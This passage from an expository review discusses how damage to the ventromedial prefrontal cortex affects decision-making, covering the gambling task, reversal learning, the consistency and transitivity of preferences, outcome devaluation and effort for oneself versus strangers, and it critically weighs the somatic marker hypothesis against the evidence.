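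In 1994, Edmund Rolls and colleagues tested whether patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could reverse a rule they had learned. Two patterns appeared on a touch screen, one at a time. Touching one won a point and touching the other lost a point. Once the patients had learned this, the experimenters switched which pattern won and which lost. The patients could say that the rule had changed but did not change their behaviour to match. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2003) found that patients whose damage was confined to the vmPFC also learned the first rule normally and then had trouble reversing it. In both studies, patients who did worse at reversing also had more trouble in everyday life.

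Fellows and Farah (2005) then reordered the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, but left the payoffs otherwise unchanged. On this version, the vmPFC patients did about as well as healthy people. This is the most damaging result for the somatic marker account of the task. The reordered game is just as uncertain and no easier to calculate, so the account predicts that players without markers would still struggle.

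Damasio's group replied that reversal learning needs an emotional signal to stop doing what used to work. If so, the patients' trouble with reversals would result from missing markers. But this reply makes markers much less important, because it means people can learn which of several uncertain options is best without them, as long as they don't have to change their minds. Maia and McClelland add that the vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that helps select actions. Damage to the connected part of the striatum also impairs reversal learning. A signal from the vmPFC could therefore influence action without representing the body.

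The group also pointed out that many vmPFC patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule keeps changing. EVR completed it easily. This is weaker evidence that they can handle reversals than it seems, because the sorting test requires people to attend to a different feature, such as shape instead of colour, while a reversal task requires them to avoid what used to win. Maia and McClelland cite evidence that switching between features depends on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex and that reversal depends on the vmPFC.

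A better objection is that the patients do leave a bad deck after a heavy loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner. So they are able to stop drawing from a deck, but a loss may not lower their estimate of it for long. Bechara and colleagues cite a statistical model by Julie Stout in which the patients' choices follow the latest result more than the whole history of the game. Someone who played that way would often return to deck B, since nine of its ten cards carry no penalty. But they would presumably have trouble with the reordered game too, and the patients did not.

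Messimeris and colleagues found that later studies mostly support a problem with reversals, although at least one did not find it. They also report that vmPFC damage does not clearly impair learning when each choice always gives the same result. When results depend on chance, findings are mixed, and an impairment may appear reliably only when both sides of the brain are damaged.

### People whose brains get less feedback from the body

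If bodily changes guide choices, people whose brains receive less information about those changes should choose worse. Researchers can test this in people with either of two medical conditions. A spinal cord injury high in the neck blocks much of the signalling between brain and body. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure degenerate, so the body no longer produces many of the usual changes.

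North and O'Carroll (2001) gave the gambling task to people with spinal injuries in the neck and found that they played about as well as uninjured people. Heims and colleagues (2004) found no impairment in people with pure autonomic failure. In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) reviewed the debate and found little evidence that bodily feedback causes good performance on the task. They also thought that players could consciously work out the payoffs, that the sweat responses were ambiguous, and that other explanations fitted the results equally well. They called the theory elegant but in need of more support.

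In 1996, before these studies appeared, Damasio was asked about interfering with bodily changes. He said that adults usually rely on the "as if" loop, so such interference should have fairly little effect. Neither neck injury nor pure autonomic failure is a complete test of the theory. After a neck injury, the vagus nerve still carries signals from the heart and gut to the brain, and hormones still travel in the blood. Pure autonomic failure usually develops in later life, after decades of learning with a normal body.

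The "as if" loop protects the theory but weakens its claim. If the body is optional, the sweating in the gambling task is at most a by-product of the process that matters, which happens inside the brain. The remaining claim, that the brain represents some outcomes as good and others as bad and uses this to choose, describes little more than valuation. The idea that these representations are simulated bodily states is more distinctive, but neither the card choices nor the sweat measurements test it.

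The patients with autonomic failure followed the instruction to make money and chose well with very little bodily arousal. This counts against the view that goal-directed action needs bodily arousal each time. It doesn't show that they lacked emotion, since they could still evaluate things and have feelings.

### Damage to the amygdala

In 1999, Bechara and colleagues compared patients who had damage on both sides of the brain to one of the theory's two main regions, the amygdala or the vmPFC. Both groups played badly, and neither developed a sweat response before risky draws. The vmPFC patients still responded when they won or lost money, but the amygdala patients did not.

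The researchers also repeatedly showed the patients a coloured slide followed by an unpleasantly loud noise. The vmPFC patients began to sweat when they saw the slide, but the amygdala patients did not. The results suggest that the amygdala helps produce an emotional response to an event as it happens, and that the vmPFC helps bring that response back when someone considers a similar event. People with amygdala damage would have no response to store, while people with vmPFC damage would store one but be unable to retrieve it.

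This pattern fits Damasio's theory well, and we would not expect it from a problem with reversals alone. But bad play in both groups doesn't prove a shared cause. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, also play badly, and Bechara and colleagues agree that they do so for other reasons, such as poor working memory. The two emotional regions also seem to matter for different choices. *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Decision Making for Risky Gains and Losses* describes patients with amygdala damage who chose badly when they might gain money but not when they might lose it. Patients with vmPFC damage chose badly in both cases.

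### Later results from dementia

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the frontal and temporal lobes, and its most common form often affects the vmPFC early. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews how patients play the gambling task. In several studies, patients with this form preferred the bad decks even when they were at an early stage or did well on standard tests. In another study, those with milder symptoms played about as well as healthy people, some of whom did badly, and some of these patients gradually moved to the good decks.

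The disease is a poor test of what the vmPFC does because it damages several regions at once. The overlap between patients and healthy people is more informative, and it appears in other studies too. In many experiments, healthy players keep choosing decks that seldom carry a penalty, including deck B, even though it loses money overall. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a particular person has lost an emotional signal.

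The same review describes a game in which players earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. Patients with this form of the disease stopped pumping earlier than healthy people did, whereas simple recklessness would have led them to pump more.

### Emotion, learning or flexibility

The vmPFC patients' difficulty with the card game looks mostly like a loss of flexibility, since they can learn that something is good but have trouble revising that when it turns bad. The best evidence is that their problem largely disappeared when the decks were reordered to remove the need for reversal. A general loss of learning would have impaired their performance on those decks too. The same kind of inflexibility appears in tests without gambling. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing pictures associated with a food after they had eaten their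 fill of it.

A loss of emotion is harder to rule out, because the patients lack a bodily response before risky draws and the amygdala results suggest that this response is part of a larger system. The lesion may have damaged two functions that are close together in the brain, or revising a value may itself be partly emotional, depending on what counts as emotion. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats goal-directed learning as involving an emotional state, although he criticises the somatic marker theory. On a definition like his, a patient who can't revise the value of a deck has lost some emotion but still has the goal of winning.

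Inflexibility also doesn't explain everything about EVR. A reversal problem might help explain why he stuck with a failing business, but it is much less useful for explaining his trouble choosing restaurants, since he had no old favourite to give up.

### The patients still play to win

These results don't suggest that the patients had stopped wanting money. They were drawn to the decks with the bigger wins and avoided a deck that had just cost them a lot. According to Damasio, they kept playing after they had lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

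One of Maia and McClelland's healthy students gave up after a second $1,250 loss, at card 30, and spread his remaining 70 draws almost evenly over the four decks, apparently at random. The patients' choices were worse than random, because they mistakenly tried to make money by favouring the decks that pay the most per card. Someone who didn't care about making money would have no reason to favour those decks so consistently.

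A similar lack of caution can help when the odds favour betting. Shiv and colleagues (2005) predicted that patients with impaired emotional responses would do better than healthy people at such gambles. In each of 20 rounds, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost. The bet returned $1.25 on average, so it made sense to take it every time. Healthy players became more cautious after losing. The patients bet more often and earned more money.

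In both games, however, the experimenters set the goal and told the patients to start. The results show only that these patients can adopt a goal and keep pursuing it through losses, at least for a session.

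## How quickly and consistently patients choose between foods and other goods

The psychologist J. F. Dashiell reported in 1937 that people take longer to choose between two things the closer those things are in value to them. Someone who loves strawberries and dislikes grapefruit will choose at once, but may hesitate between strawberries and raspberries. Hesitating over cereal is therefore not a symptom in itself. The story about patients who get stuck on near-identical options implies that they take much longer than healthy people over the same choices, which researchers can check by timing both groups in a laboratory.

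Researchers can also check whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, even though no single answer to "strawberries or raspberries?" is wrong. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity requires them to prefer A to C. If they pick C over A, their choices form a cycle. A person whose preferences really were cyclic could keep swapping A for C, C for B and B for A without getting closer to what they want, and a trader could charge them for every swap. Severe inconsistency would cast doubt on whether a patient has goals at all, not just on how well they pursue them.

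### Fruit, puppies and landscapes

In 2007, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested how consistently people with vmPFC damage make choices. They showed participants every possible pair within a set of foods, a set of colours and a set of famous people, and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to work out how each person ranked the items in each set, then counted the choices that contradicted that ranking. Fellows (2010), in *Damaged Self, Damaged Control*, reports that these patients made more inconsistent choices than either healthy people or patients whose frontal damage spared the vmPFC.

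That test used pencil and paper and did not time the choices. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, moved it to a computer and made it longer. They tested 15 patients with vmPFC damage, eight with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. The test used five categories of 12 items each: fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies' faces. Each person chose between the items in all 66 pairs in each category, making 330 choices in total. The researchers told people to choose as quickly as they could without choosing at random and to treat each pair separately, but did not mention consistency.

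The vmPFC patients chose less consistently than both of the other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Overall, the vmPFC patients went against their own rankings in about 9% of choices. The five patients with damage on both sides of the brain averaged 40 such choices, and the ten with damage on one side averaged about 24. With so few people in each subgroup, this difference could be due to chance.

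Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would make about 83 inconsistent choices out of 330, or 25%, under the same scoring. The figure is below 50% because the researchers infer the ranking from the choices themselves, so even random choices partly agree with it. One patient, whom the researchers describe as extremely poor at the task, made 59 inconsistent choices. Most patients made far fewer, and their choices mostly followed an order of preference.

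Trouble with the task's format doesn't explain the vmPFC patients' inconsistent preferences well. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues also asked everyone to judge which of two men looked older, which of two lines was longer and which of two patches was closer to pure blue. The vmPFC patients made slightly more mistakes than the others, but the difference was not reliable, and their difficulty with preferences was disproportionately large. Poor memory for earlier answers doesn't explain the result well either, because the patients with other frontal damage did somewhat worse on a memory test than the vmPFC patients but had more consistent preferences.

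Eight of the vmPFC patients had also taken a test of reversal learning. Difficulty with this kind of learning seems to explain much of vmPFC patients' trouble with the gambling task. The patient who made 59 inconsistent choices did about as well on the test as healthy people. Among the other seven, inconsistent choices were only weakly linked to trouble with reversals. The two may therefore be separate problems, although vmPFC damage often causes both.

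### Flat values, hasty choices or unstable values

The vmPFC patients took about as long to choose as healthy people, which goes against the idea that such patients get stuck when making decisions. In all five categories, they and the other participants chose faster between items that were far apart in their ranking than between items that were close together. The only exception was vegetables, where patients with frontal damage outside the vmPFC slowed down less than healthy people for close pairs.

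Henri-Bhargava and colleagues compared three explanations for choices that are erratic but not slow:

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Expected decision times |
|---|---|---|
| Flat values | All the options seem about equally good | Slow throughout if the person dithers, fast throughout if they pick without caring, or much the same for easy and hard pairs |
| Hasty choices | The person answers before finishing the comparison | Faster than healthy people's |
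| Unstable values | Each option has a distinct value, but that value changes from moment to moment | Ordinary |

The researchers favoured the explanation that the patients' values are unstable. On this account, a patient may value strawberries more than raspberries now and less a few minutes later. Each comparison works normally, so it takes the normal time, and the researchers find contradictions only when they put the answers together.

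Damasio suspected that EVR's options had become "hopelessly flat", which is a version of the flat-value account. The decision times are evidence against this account as a general description of vmPFC damage, because patients who found everything about equally good should not find some pairs easier than others. The number of inconsistent choices is also evidence against it, because people with flat values would choose almost at random.

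The evidence that patients' values are unstable is weaker than the evidence that they are not flat. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues inferred instability mostly by ruling out other explanations, and a study of 15 patients could easily miss a modest difference in speed. Unstable values should also slightly weaken the link between ranking and decision time, because a ranking built from many choices would less accurately reflect what the patient preferred at any one moment. But a study of this size would not have missed patients who regularly took minutes to pick a vegetable.

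### Real snacks and imaginary apartments

Choosing between pictures of puppies has no consequences, and patients might take more care when they get what they choose. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* with choices between real snack foods in varying amounts. They checked whether the choices obeyed the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a rule from economics. Choices obey the rule if and only if some consistent ranking could have produced them all.

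Suppose someone picks two chocolate bars and one bag of crisps when they could have had one bar and three bags. This suggests that they like the first option at least as much as the second. Later they pick one bar and three bags when they could have had two bars and two bags, which suggests that they like one bar and three bags at least as much as their original choice with an extra bag of crisps. If they like having more snacks, both choices can't follow from one fixed ranking.

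People with vmPFC damage were more likely than others to break the rule, so having something at stake does not remove the inconsistency. However, this experiment is not fully independent of the 2012 one, because seven vmPFC patients took part in both. The result could equally reflect unstable values or a lack of coherent values. Someone who wants chocolate in one round and crisps in the next can break the rule while choosing what they want most each time.

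Everyday decisions are usually more complex than a choice between two snacks. Fellows had earlier asked 13 patients with vmPFC damage to choose a rental apartment, using a board that listed facts such as rent and noise level for several apartments. Healthy people and patients with other frontal damage mostly compared the apartments on one kind of fact at a time, such as rent, while the vmPFC patients tended to look at one apartment at a time. The task involved no risk or uncertainty, so the damage seems to affect how people approach a decision even when all the relevant facts are available.

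EVR's habit of studying restaurants one by one seems similar to searching apartment by apartment. Comparing rents lets a person quickly rule out the apartments they can't afford, whereas studying each apartment in turn leaves them with several detailed impressions and no obvious way to shorten the list. This might prolong a decision, but the difference in search pattern does not show that the patients took longer.

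The patients also differed from EVR in how thoroughly they searched for the best option. Some shoppers search exhaustively even when many options would do, partly to avoid regretting their choice. *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) reports that patients with vmPFC damage seem to do this less often than healthy people. Fellows connects this with evidence that they feel less regret. In one gambling experiment, they were as disappointed as other people by a loss, but were not sadder when they learned that the other gamble would have won. Loss of regret alone would not explain EVR's behaviour, since it should have led him to settle for the first decent restaurant.

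### Fifteen answers to the same question

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) point out in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* that counting inconsistent choices can't show what kind of inconsistency a patient has. A patient who picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A may have circular preferences, or may normally prefer A to C and have wavered. Researchers have to repeat the choice between A and C to find out, because a patient with circular preferences will keep picking C, while one who wavered will usually pick A.

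Yu and colleagues tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, ten with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. On each trial, participants chose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles. In each category, five items made ten pairs, and each pair appeared 15 times. The researchers showed every possible pair from another ten or eleven items per category once, to count inconsistent choices by the older method as well. Each person made about 600 choices, usually over two sessions on different days. To discourage people from repeating remembered answers, the researchers spaced out the repeats and switched the items between left and right.

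They also made the choices hard by picking artworks and chocolate bars that people tend to like about equally, and gambles that were worth the same on average. Choosing between the chocolate bars is probably the closest that any of these experiments comes to choosing a breakfast cereal from a shelf. Participants could take as long as they needed.

Because almost nobody gives the same answer every time, Yu and colleagues needed a definition of transitivity that allows for changes of mind. They used what they call the mixture model. In this model, a person has a complete ranking in mind at each choice, but the ranking may be different at the next choice. If the model is right, the proportions of choices must satisfy the triangle inequality for any three items:

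P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when offered A and B. If the person always follows a single ranking, each probability is either 1 or 0. The left side could then exceed 1 only if the ranking put A above B and B above C but not A above C, which is impossible. If the person switches between several rankings, the left side is an average of its values under each ranking, so it is also at most 1.

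Suppose a patient picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The left side is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, well within the limit. Yet if the researchers asked each question once, and the answers were independent, this patient would give circular answers 24% of the time, despite having a mild but transitive preference for A, then B, then C. The chance of picking A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4%, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 9.6%.

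A person with truly circular preferences might, over many repeats, pick A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time each. The left side would then be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, far above the limit.

### What the repeated choices showed

Each person took the test once per category, which made 39 tests for the vmPFC patients. None showed a significant violation.

| | vmPFC damage | Other frontal damage | Healthy people |
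|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| Significant violations of the triangle inequality | 0 of 39 tests | 1 of 30 tests | 5 of 60 tests |
| Inconsistent choices when each pair came up once | 9.9% | 9.1% | 5.7% |

One patient chose their favourite gamble over their second favourite every time, and the second over the third 93% of the time, but chose the favourite over the third only 87% of the time. That gives 1.00 + 0.93 − 0.87 = 1.06, slightly over the limit. With only 15 repeats of each pair, an excess this small can arise by chance, and the full test of this patient's gambles was borderline.

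The vmPFC patients still chose less consistently than healthy people on the pairs that came up once, roughly as in earlier studies. Yu and colleagues conclude that the patients' preferences vary more but are transitive. They think the damage makes valuations less steady, but patients still choose whatever they value most at the time.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than this suggests. Somebody who tossed a coin for every choice would pass easily, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So would somebody whose choices were mildly circular. If they picked A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time, the total would be 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Variable choices bring every proportion closer to a half, where the inequality always holds, so a patient who wavers is less likely to fail the test than a healthy person who chooses more steadily. This may partly explain why only the comparison groups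 violated the inequality, and those violations don't show that the patients were more rational.

The proportions of repeats in which patients chose one item over another help to rule out random choice. Yu and colleagues report them for the four patients who made the most inconsistent choices. One of these patients chose a favourite artwork over each of the other four in at least 93% of repeats, which is too consistent to be chance. Another patient's proportions for artworks all lay between 53% and 73%, which is not far from guessing, but the same patient picked one gamble over another 93% of the time. So even the least consistent patients had some firm preferences. The experiment makes it very unlikely that vmPFC damage generally leaves people with strongly circular preferences, though it can't exclude weakly circular ones in some patients.

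### Noise and speed

The drift diffusion model is a standard way to analyse quick choices. In the model, a pointer starts halfway between two lines, one for each option. It moves a little every hundredth of a second, and the person chooses the option whose line it reaches first. The pointer drifts steadily towards the better option, and drifts faster when the options are further apart in value, but random noise can also push it either way.

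In the version Yu and colleagues used, the drift in each step is *d* × *v*^α, where *v* is how many places apart the two items are in the person's own ranking and *d* sets the general speed. The exponent α lets an increase in the gap from one place to two matter more or less than an increase from three to four. The noise has a standard deviation of ε. The model also includes a starting point, which may be off-centre, and a fixed time for seeing the items and pressing the key.

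The model accounts for the pattern Dashiell described. When two items are close in value, the drift is slow and the pointer takes longer to reach a line. Noise then has more influence on which line it reaches, so people contradict themselves most often over close pairs. Higher noise makes the pointer reach one of the lines sooner, and more often the wrong one. A noisier chooser should therefore be faster and less consistent.

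The vmPFC patients fitted this description, with average noise of 0.12, against 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for patients with other frontal damage. The groups did not differ reliably on anything else in the model. vmPFC patients with more noise also tended to make more inconsistent choices on the pairs that came up once.

The patients also chose quickly. When they chose in line with their own ranking, they took 1.9 seconds on average, against 2.3 seconds for healthy people, a difference that could be due to chance. When they chose against it, they took 4.8 seconds and healthy people took 6.4, a statistically significant difference. Everyone takes longer to choose against their ranking because they do so mostly when the two options are ranked close together. A patient who gets stuck on near-identical options should have been slowest on these choices.

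Noise explains the patients' greater speed better than haste does, though with 13 patients this is not certain. In the model, a hasty person puts the two lines closer together, so the pointer has less far to go. Yu and colleagues kept that distance the same for everyone, because the model can't estimate it together with the drift and the noise. With the distance fixed, haste should show up as faster drift as well as more noise, but the patients' drift was not reliably faster.

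A typical patient from this study who went to buy cereal would probably choose a box in a few seconds and might well choose a different one next time. That is very unlike spending hours choosing a restaurant. It is closer to the behaviour of Phineas Gage, the railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his frontal lobes in 1848 and whose doctor described him as "capricious and vacillating".

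### The other frontal patients

In this study, the patients with other frontal damage went against their own rankings in 9.1% of the choices they made once, almost as often as the vmPFC patients. This complicates accounts of what the vmPFC does, because in the earlier studies only vmPFC damage made people less consistent.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may be responsible, because earlier studies did not include them and other frontal regions help people make decisions about risk. But they report that the differences between groups did not depend on whether the choices were between artworks, chocolate bars or gambles, which makes this explanation less likely. They argue more convincingly that the two groups of patients differed in other ways. The patients with other frontal damage did not make noisier choices on the repeated pairs. None of them individually made significantly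 more inconsistent choices than healthy people, whereas three of the vmPFC patients did, even after a correction for testing many people.

The comparison group had only ten members, and the increase may not replicate. If it does, stable preferences depend on frontal regions beyond the vmPFC. Yu and colleagues think that several regions contribute to valuation, so others can partly compensate when one is lost. They mention the striatum, which also responds to the value of options, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. People with hippocampal damage also choose less consistently. The patients had lived with their injuries for about ten years on average, so other regions had plenty of time to compensate.

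People might choose consistently partly because they remember what they chose before, or because a familiar situation brings the same preferences to mind. The vmPFC is involved in both kinds of memory, so damage to it might make choices less consistent even if it doesn't hold the values themselves. On that view, patients can still work out what something is worth to them, but have to do so afresh each time.

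These experiments show that people can lose much of a brain region that many researchers regard as central to emotion and still mostly choose what they like better. Messimeris and colleagues describe the effects on consistency as small, when studies find them at all. The results also don't show that weaker emotion made the preferences unstable, because neither Yu and colleagues nor Henri-Bhargava and colleagues measured how strongly patients responded emotionally to the things they chose between.

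### How EVR could still take hours

Fellows cautions that nobody has systematically linked these patients' inconsistent preferences in the laboratory to their behaviour in real life, such as EVR's inability to choose. The experiments differ from EVR's evenings out in several ways that might matter.

EVR had to draw up his own list of restaurants and decide when to stop comparing them, and unstable values could make stopping very hard. Suppose he compared the whole list repeatedly and settled only on a restaurant that came out best three times in a row. If his values were so unstable that every restaurant was equally likely to come out best each time, he would need an average of seven comparisons with two restaurants and 111 with ten. No one has shown that EVR followed a rule like this, but it illustrates how a small problem in choosing between two options could become a large one with a long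 list.

A restaurant also has many more features than a picture of a puppy. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews studies of choices between options with several features and concludes that the vmPFC and neighbouring regions are important for judging value when a decision is complex. Someone who gives more weight to the menu on one occasion and to the seating on the next will keep changing their mind, even if they judge each feature reliably. But complexity alone probably does not produce endless searching, because patients in the apartment experiment were, if anything, less determined than healthy people to find the best option.

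The lack of a deadline probably isn't enough to explain EVR's slowness either. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues asked people to hurry, but Yu and colleagues did not, and their patients still chose quickly. Even so, someone with hundreds of choices to get through and a researcher nearby has a reason to keep going, whereas EVR had no such reason and could always drive to another restaurant.

Damasio's patient who spent half an hour choosing between two appointment dates is harder to explain in these ways, because he had only two options and a researcher was waiting for his answer. But people can choose between chocolate bars by noticing which they would rather have. There is little to like or dislike about an appointment date, so the patient looked for reasons, and he could always think of another one. In the computer tasks, a single key press also ends the comparison and brings up the next pair.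 The patient had to end the comparison himself, which Damasio thought he could not do.

EVR may have been unusual because his lesion extended well beyond the vmPFC, but that can't fully explain the discrepancy, since relatives questioned by Barrash and colleagues often described vmPFC patients as indecisive. But relatives see decisions such as how to spend a free afternoon, and a patient can struggle with those and still choose quickly between two chocolate bars. Relatives might also call someone indecisive who decides quickly but keeps changing their mind.

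Fellows suggests that a weakened ability to compare values could make some patients choose capriciously and others lose interest in choosing, perhaps depending on the situation. One deficit could then explain very different behaviour, but the idea is hard to test unless researchers can predict which patients will behave in which way. The idea also doesn't fit EVR well, since he was keenly interested in choosing. The most likely explanation is that he had unstable preferences, like many patients with this damage, and an unusual difficulty in stopping. To test this, researchers would have to let patients gather their own options without telling them when to stop.

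## Whether patients work for food, spend effort and stay with a goal

Choosing between two chocolate bars on a screen shows which one a patient prefers, but not what they would do to get it or whether they would stop once they no longer wanted it. To test whether people with vmPFC damage would stop, Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, let them earn food and then fed them so much of it that it lost its appeal.

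### Two keys and two foods

This way of telling goals from habits is called outcome devaluation and comes from research on animals. An animal learns that two actions bring different foods. The experimenter then makes one food less attractive, often by letting the animal eat its fill of it, and offers both actions again. An animal that was acting to get that food should now favour the other action, while one that had only learned that an action is worth doing has no reason to change.

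Manohar and Akam (2017), in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*, a commentary on the study, describe the human version:

1. Participants learned to press one key for a savoury food and another for a sweet one. Two vending machines dropped the food in capsules, and participants ate it. The researchers had picked foods that each person liked about equally.
2. Participants could then press either key as often as they wanted, to collect food to eat afterwards.
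3. The researchers gave them a bowlful of one of the foods and told them to eat as much as they could.
4. Participants could use both keys again, knowing that they would eat everything they collected once the session was over.

The study compared six people with vmPFC damage, a group with temporal lobe damage and a healthy group. After eating a bowlful of one food, the healthy people and the temporal lobe patients chose the key for that food less often than before, but the vmPFC patients chose it just as often. The vmPFC patients had learned to use the keys as well as the other groups and, like them, rated the food they had filled up on as less desirable.

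A patient might eat a bowl of crisps, say they no longer liked crisps, and then keep collecting crisps they would soon have to eat.

Six patients is a small group, but researchers have found something similar in monkeys. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes the monkey version of the task, in which each object in a pair is associated with a different food. Once healthy monkeys have eaten their fill of one food, they start choosing the objects that go with the other. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* compares healthy rhesus monkeys with monkeys that had lesions in one of two frontal regions. Monkeys with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes, which partly corresponds to the human vmPFC, learned the objects at least as quickly as healthy monkeys and ate roughly as much when given one food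 freely, but they shifted their choices less afterwards. Monkeys with damage further to the side shifted normally, although they did badly on a different task that required following a strategy. The problem with the unwanted food is therefore not a general effect of frontal damage.

### Getting food without acting on a goal

In the technical sense, an action is goal-directed only if it changes with what the person currently wants. Eating the bowlful of food changed what the vmPFC patients wanted, but they chose keys as before, so their choice of key was not goal-directed in this sense. Most people would still say the patients were pursuing a goal, because they were getting food.

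This conclusion applies only to the choice between the two foods, because someone can want to eat and still be careless about which food they collect. To test whether the patients were pursuing food at all, the researchers could have let them eat their fill of both foods. If a patient kept filling capsules after that, it would be hard to say they were trying to get something to eat. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a patient who drives to a restaurant when hungry is acting out of habit.

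Reber and colleagues interpret the patients' normal learning as a sign that their habits were intact. "Habit" is a slightly odd word for pressing a key they had first seen that day, but the patients' choices resembled habits in one important way, because the patients chose what had worked before instead of what they wanted now.

To choose the right key, a person must know at least which key brings which food, how much they want each food, and how these two facts bear on what to press. The ratings suggest that the patients knew how much they wanted each food. They probably also knew which key brought which food, since they could see the food drop out of a particular machine, although a person can learn that a key is good without attending to what it delivers. Most likely, then, the patients failed to combine these two facts when choosing a key.

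This would fit a wider pattern. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* describes patients with frontal damage who can explain rules, intentions and social conventions accurately but then violate them. Researchers call this goal neglect. Similarly, some patients in the Iowa gambling task worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them.

The result is hard to explain if emotion supplies goals. The patients' evaluation of the food changed normally after the meal, but they did not act on it, so losing the ability to like and dislike food does not explain their behaviour. A supporter of Damasio's theory could reply that a rating is a considered answer, and that the patients lacked a quick bodily signal when they pressed the key. The ratings can't rule this out. Patients could also have inferred from the empty bowl that they ought to be tired of crisps, and rated them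 accordingly.

Hunger probably depends more on other regions than on the vmPFC. Lyu, Bruss and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain damage of 358 people who had rated their appetite, and linked loss of appetite to damage involving the insula (*Lesions involving the insula are associated with reduced appetite and weight loss*). If vmPFC patients keep their appetite, they have a reason to look for food even when they are bad at adjusting which food they go for.

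### Food kept arriving during the test

In the classic animal experiment, no food arrives during the final test, so the animal has to rely on what it learned earlier about which action brings which food. In the human experiment, the vending machines kept dropping capsules, and Manohar and Akam point out that this provides another way to succeed.

Suppose a healthy participant has learned only that the left key is good. After eating a bowl of crisps, they press it, see more crisps drop out, and realise they don't want them. After a few more presses, they switch to the other key. This person behaves correctly without having predicted what the left key would bring, so the healthy group's success doesn't prove that they were acting on such predictions. The patients may just have been slow to change after an unwelcome result, as they often are in tests of reversal learning.

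Manohar and Akam suggest two further experiments. One would withhold the food until the test was over, so that participants could not learn from seeing it. In the other, participants would not eat a bowlful of food, but one key would stop delivering it. If vmPFC patients kept pressing the useless key, their problem would be general inflexibility. If they gave up as quickly as healthy people did, it would be more specific to changes in what they want.

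The objection is good, but it affects the explanation more than the finding. Delivering food gave participants two ways to reach the right answer, and the patients used neither. If they were generally inflexible, they may have been pursuing a goal they were slow to revise. If the problem was specific to changes in desire, their choice of key never depended on how much they wanted the food.

### Squeezing a handle for money

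Getting dinner usually takes more effort than pressing a key, which takes almost none. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) measured how hard people were willing to work for a reward. The study tested 25 people with vmPFC damage, 15 with brain damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Twenty-five is a large group for research on vmPFC damage, where many studies have fewer than ten patients.

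Each participant began by squeezing a handle as hard as they could, so the researchers could adjust the task to their strength. On every trial they chose between resting for one credit and working for two to ten credits. Working meant squeezing at 30% to 70% of their maximum force for at least one second. The researchers later converted the credits into money. On half of the trials the money went to the participant, and on the other half it went to a stranger they had met without learning who it was.

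When the money was for themselves, the vmPFC patients chose to work about as often as patients with other brain damage and healthy people. They earned as much as the other patients and about 5% less than the healthy people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data on willingness to work were about three times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed, which is fairly modest support for there being no difference.

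The vmPFC patients worked less for the stranger. They earned about 27% fewer credits for the stranger than healthy people did, and about 24% fewer than the patients with other damage. This was partly because they chose to rest more often. But even when they had agreed to work for the stranger, they were less likely to squeeze hard enough:

| Attempts that reached the required force | For themselves | For the stranger |
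|---|---|---|
| People with vmPFC damage | 95% | 87% |
| Healthy people | 98% | 97% |

Weak hands can't explain this, since the same patients nearly always succeeded when they were working for themselves. Lockwood and colleagues call the pattern "superficial prosociality", meaning that the patients sometimes decided to help but did not follow through.

The researchers used a model to separate how much people dislike effort from how consistently they choose. In the model that fitted best, the value of an offer is

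value = reward − *K* × effort²

where *K* measures how strongly effort puts a person off. Because effort is squared, doubling it makes the cost four times as large. When working for themselves, the vmPFC patients had about the same *K* as patients with other damage. When working for the stranger, theirs was about twice as high. All the groups had a higher *K* for the stranger than for themselves, so the damage seems to exaggerate a bias that most people have.

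The vmPFC patients were statistically less sensitive to effort than healthy people. They accepted 81% of the easiest offers and 63% of the hardest, compared with 92% and 64% for healthy people. The difference came from turning down more of the easy work and does not indicate greater determination. Patients with damage elsewhere did not differ reliably from either group, so the reduced sensitivity may not be specific to vmPFC damage.

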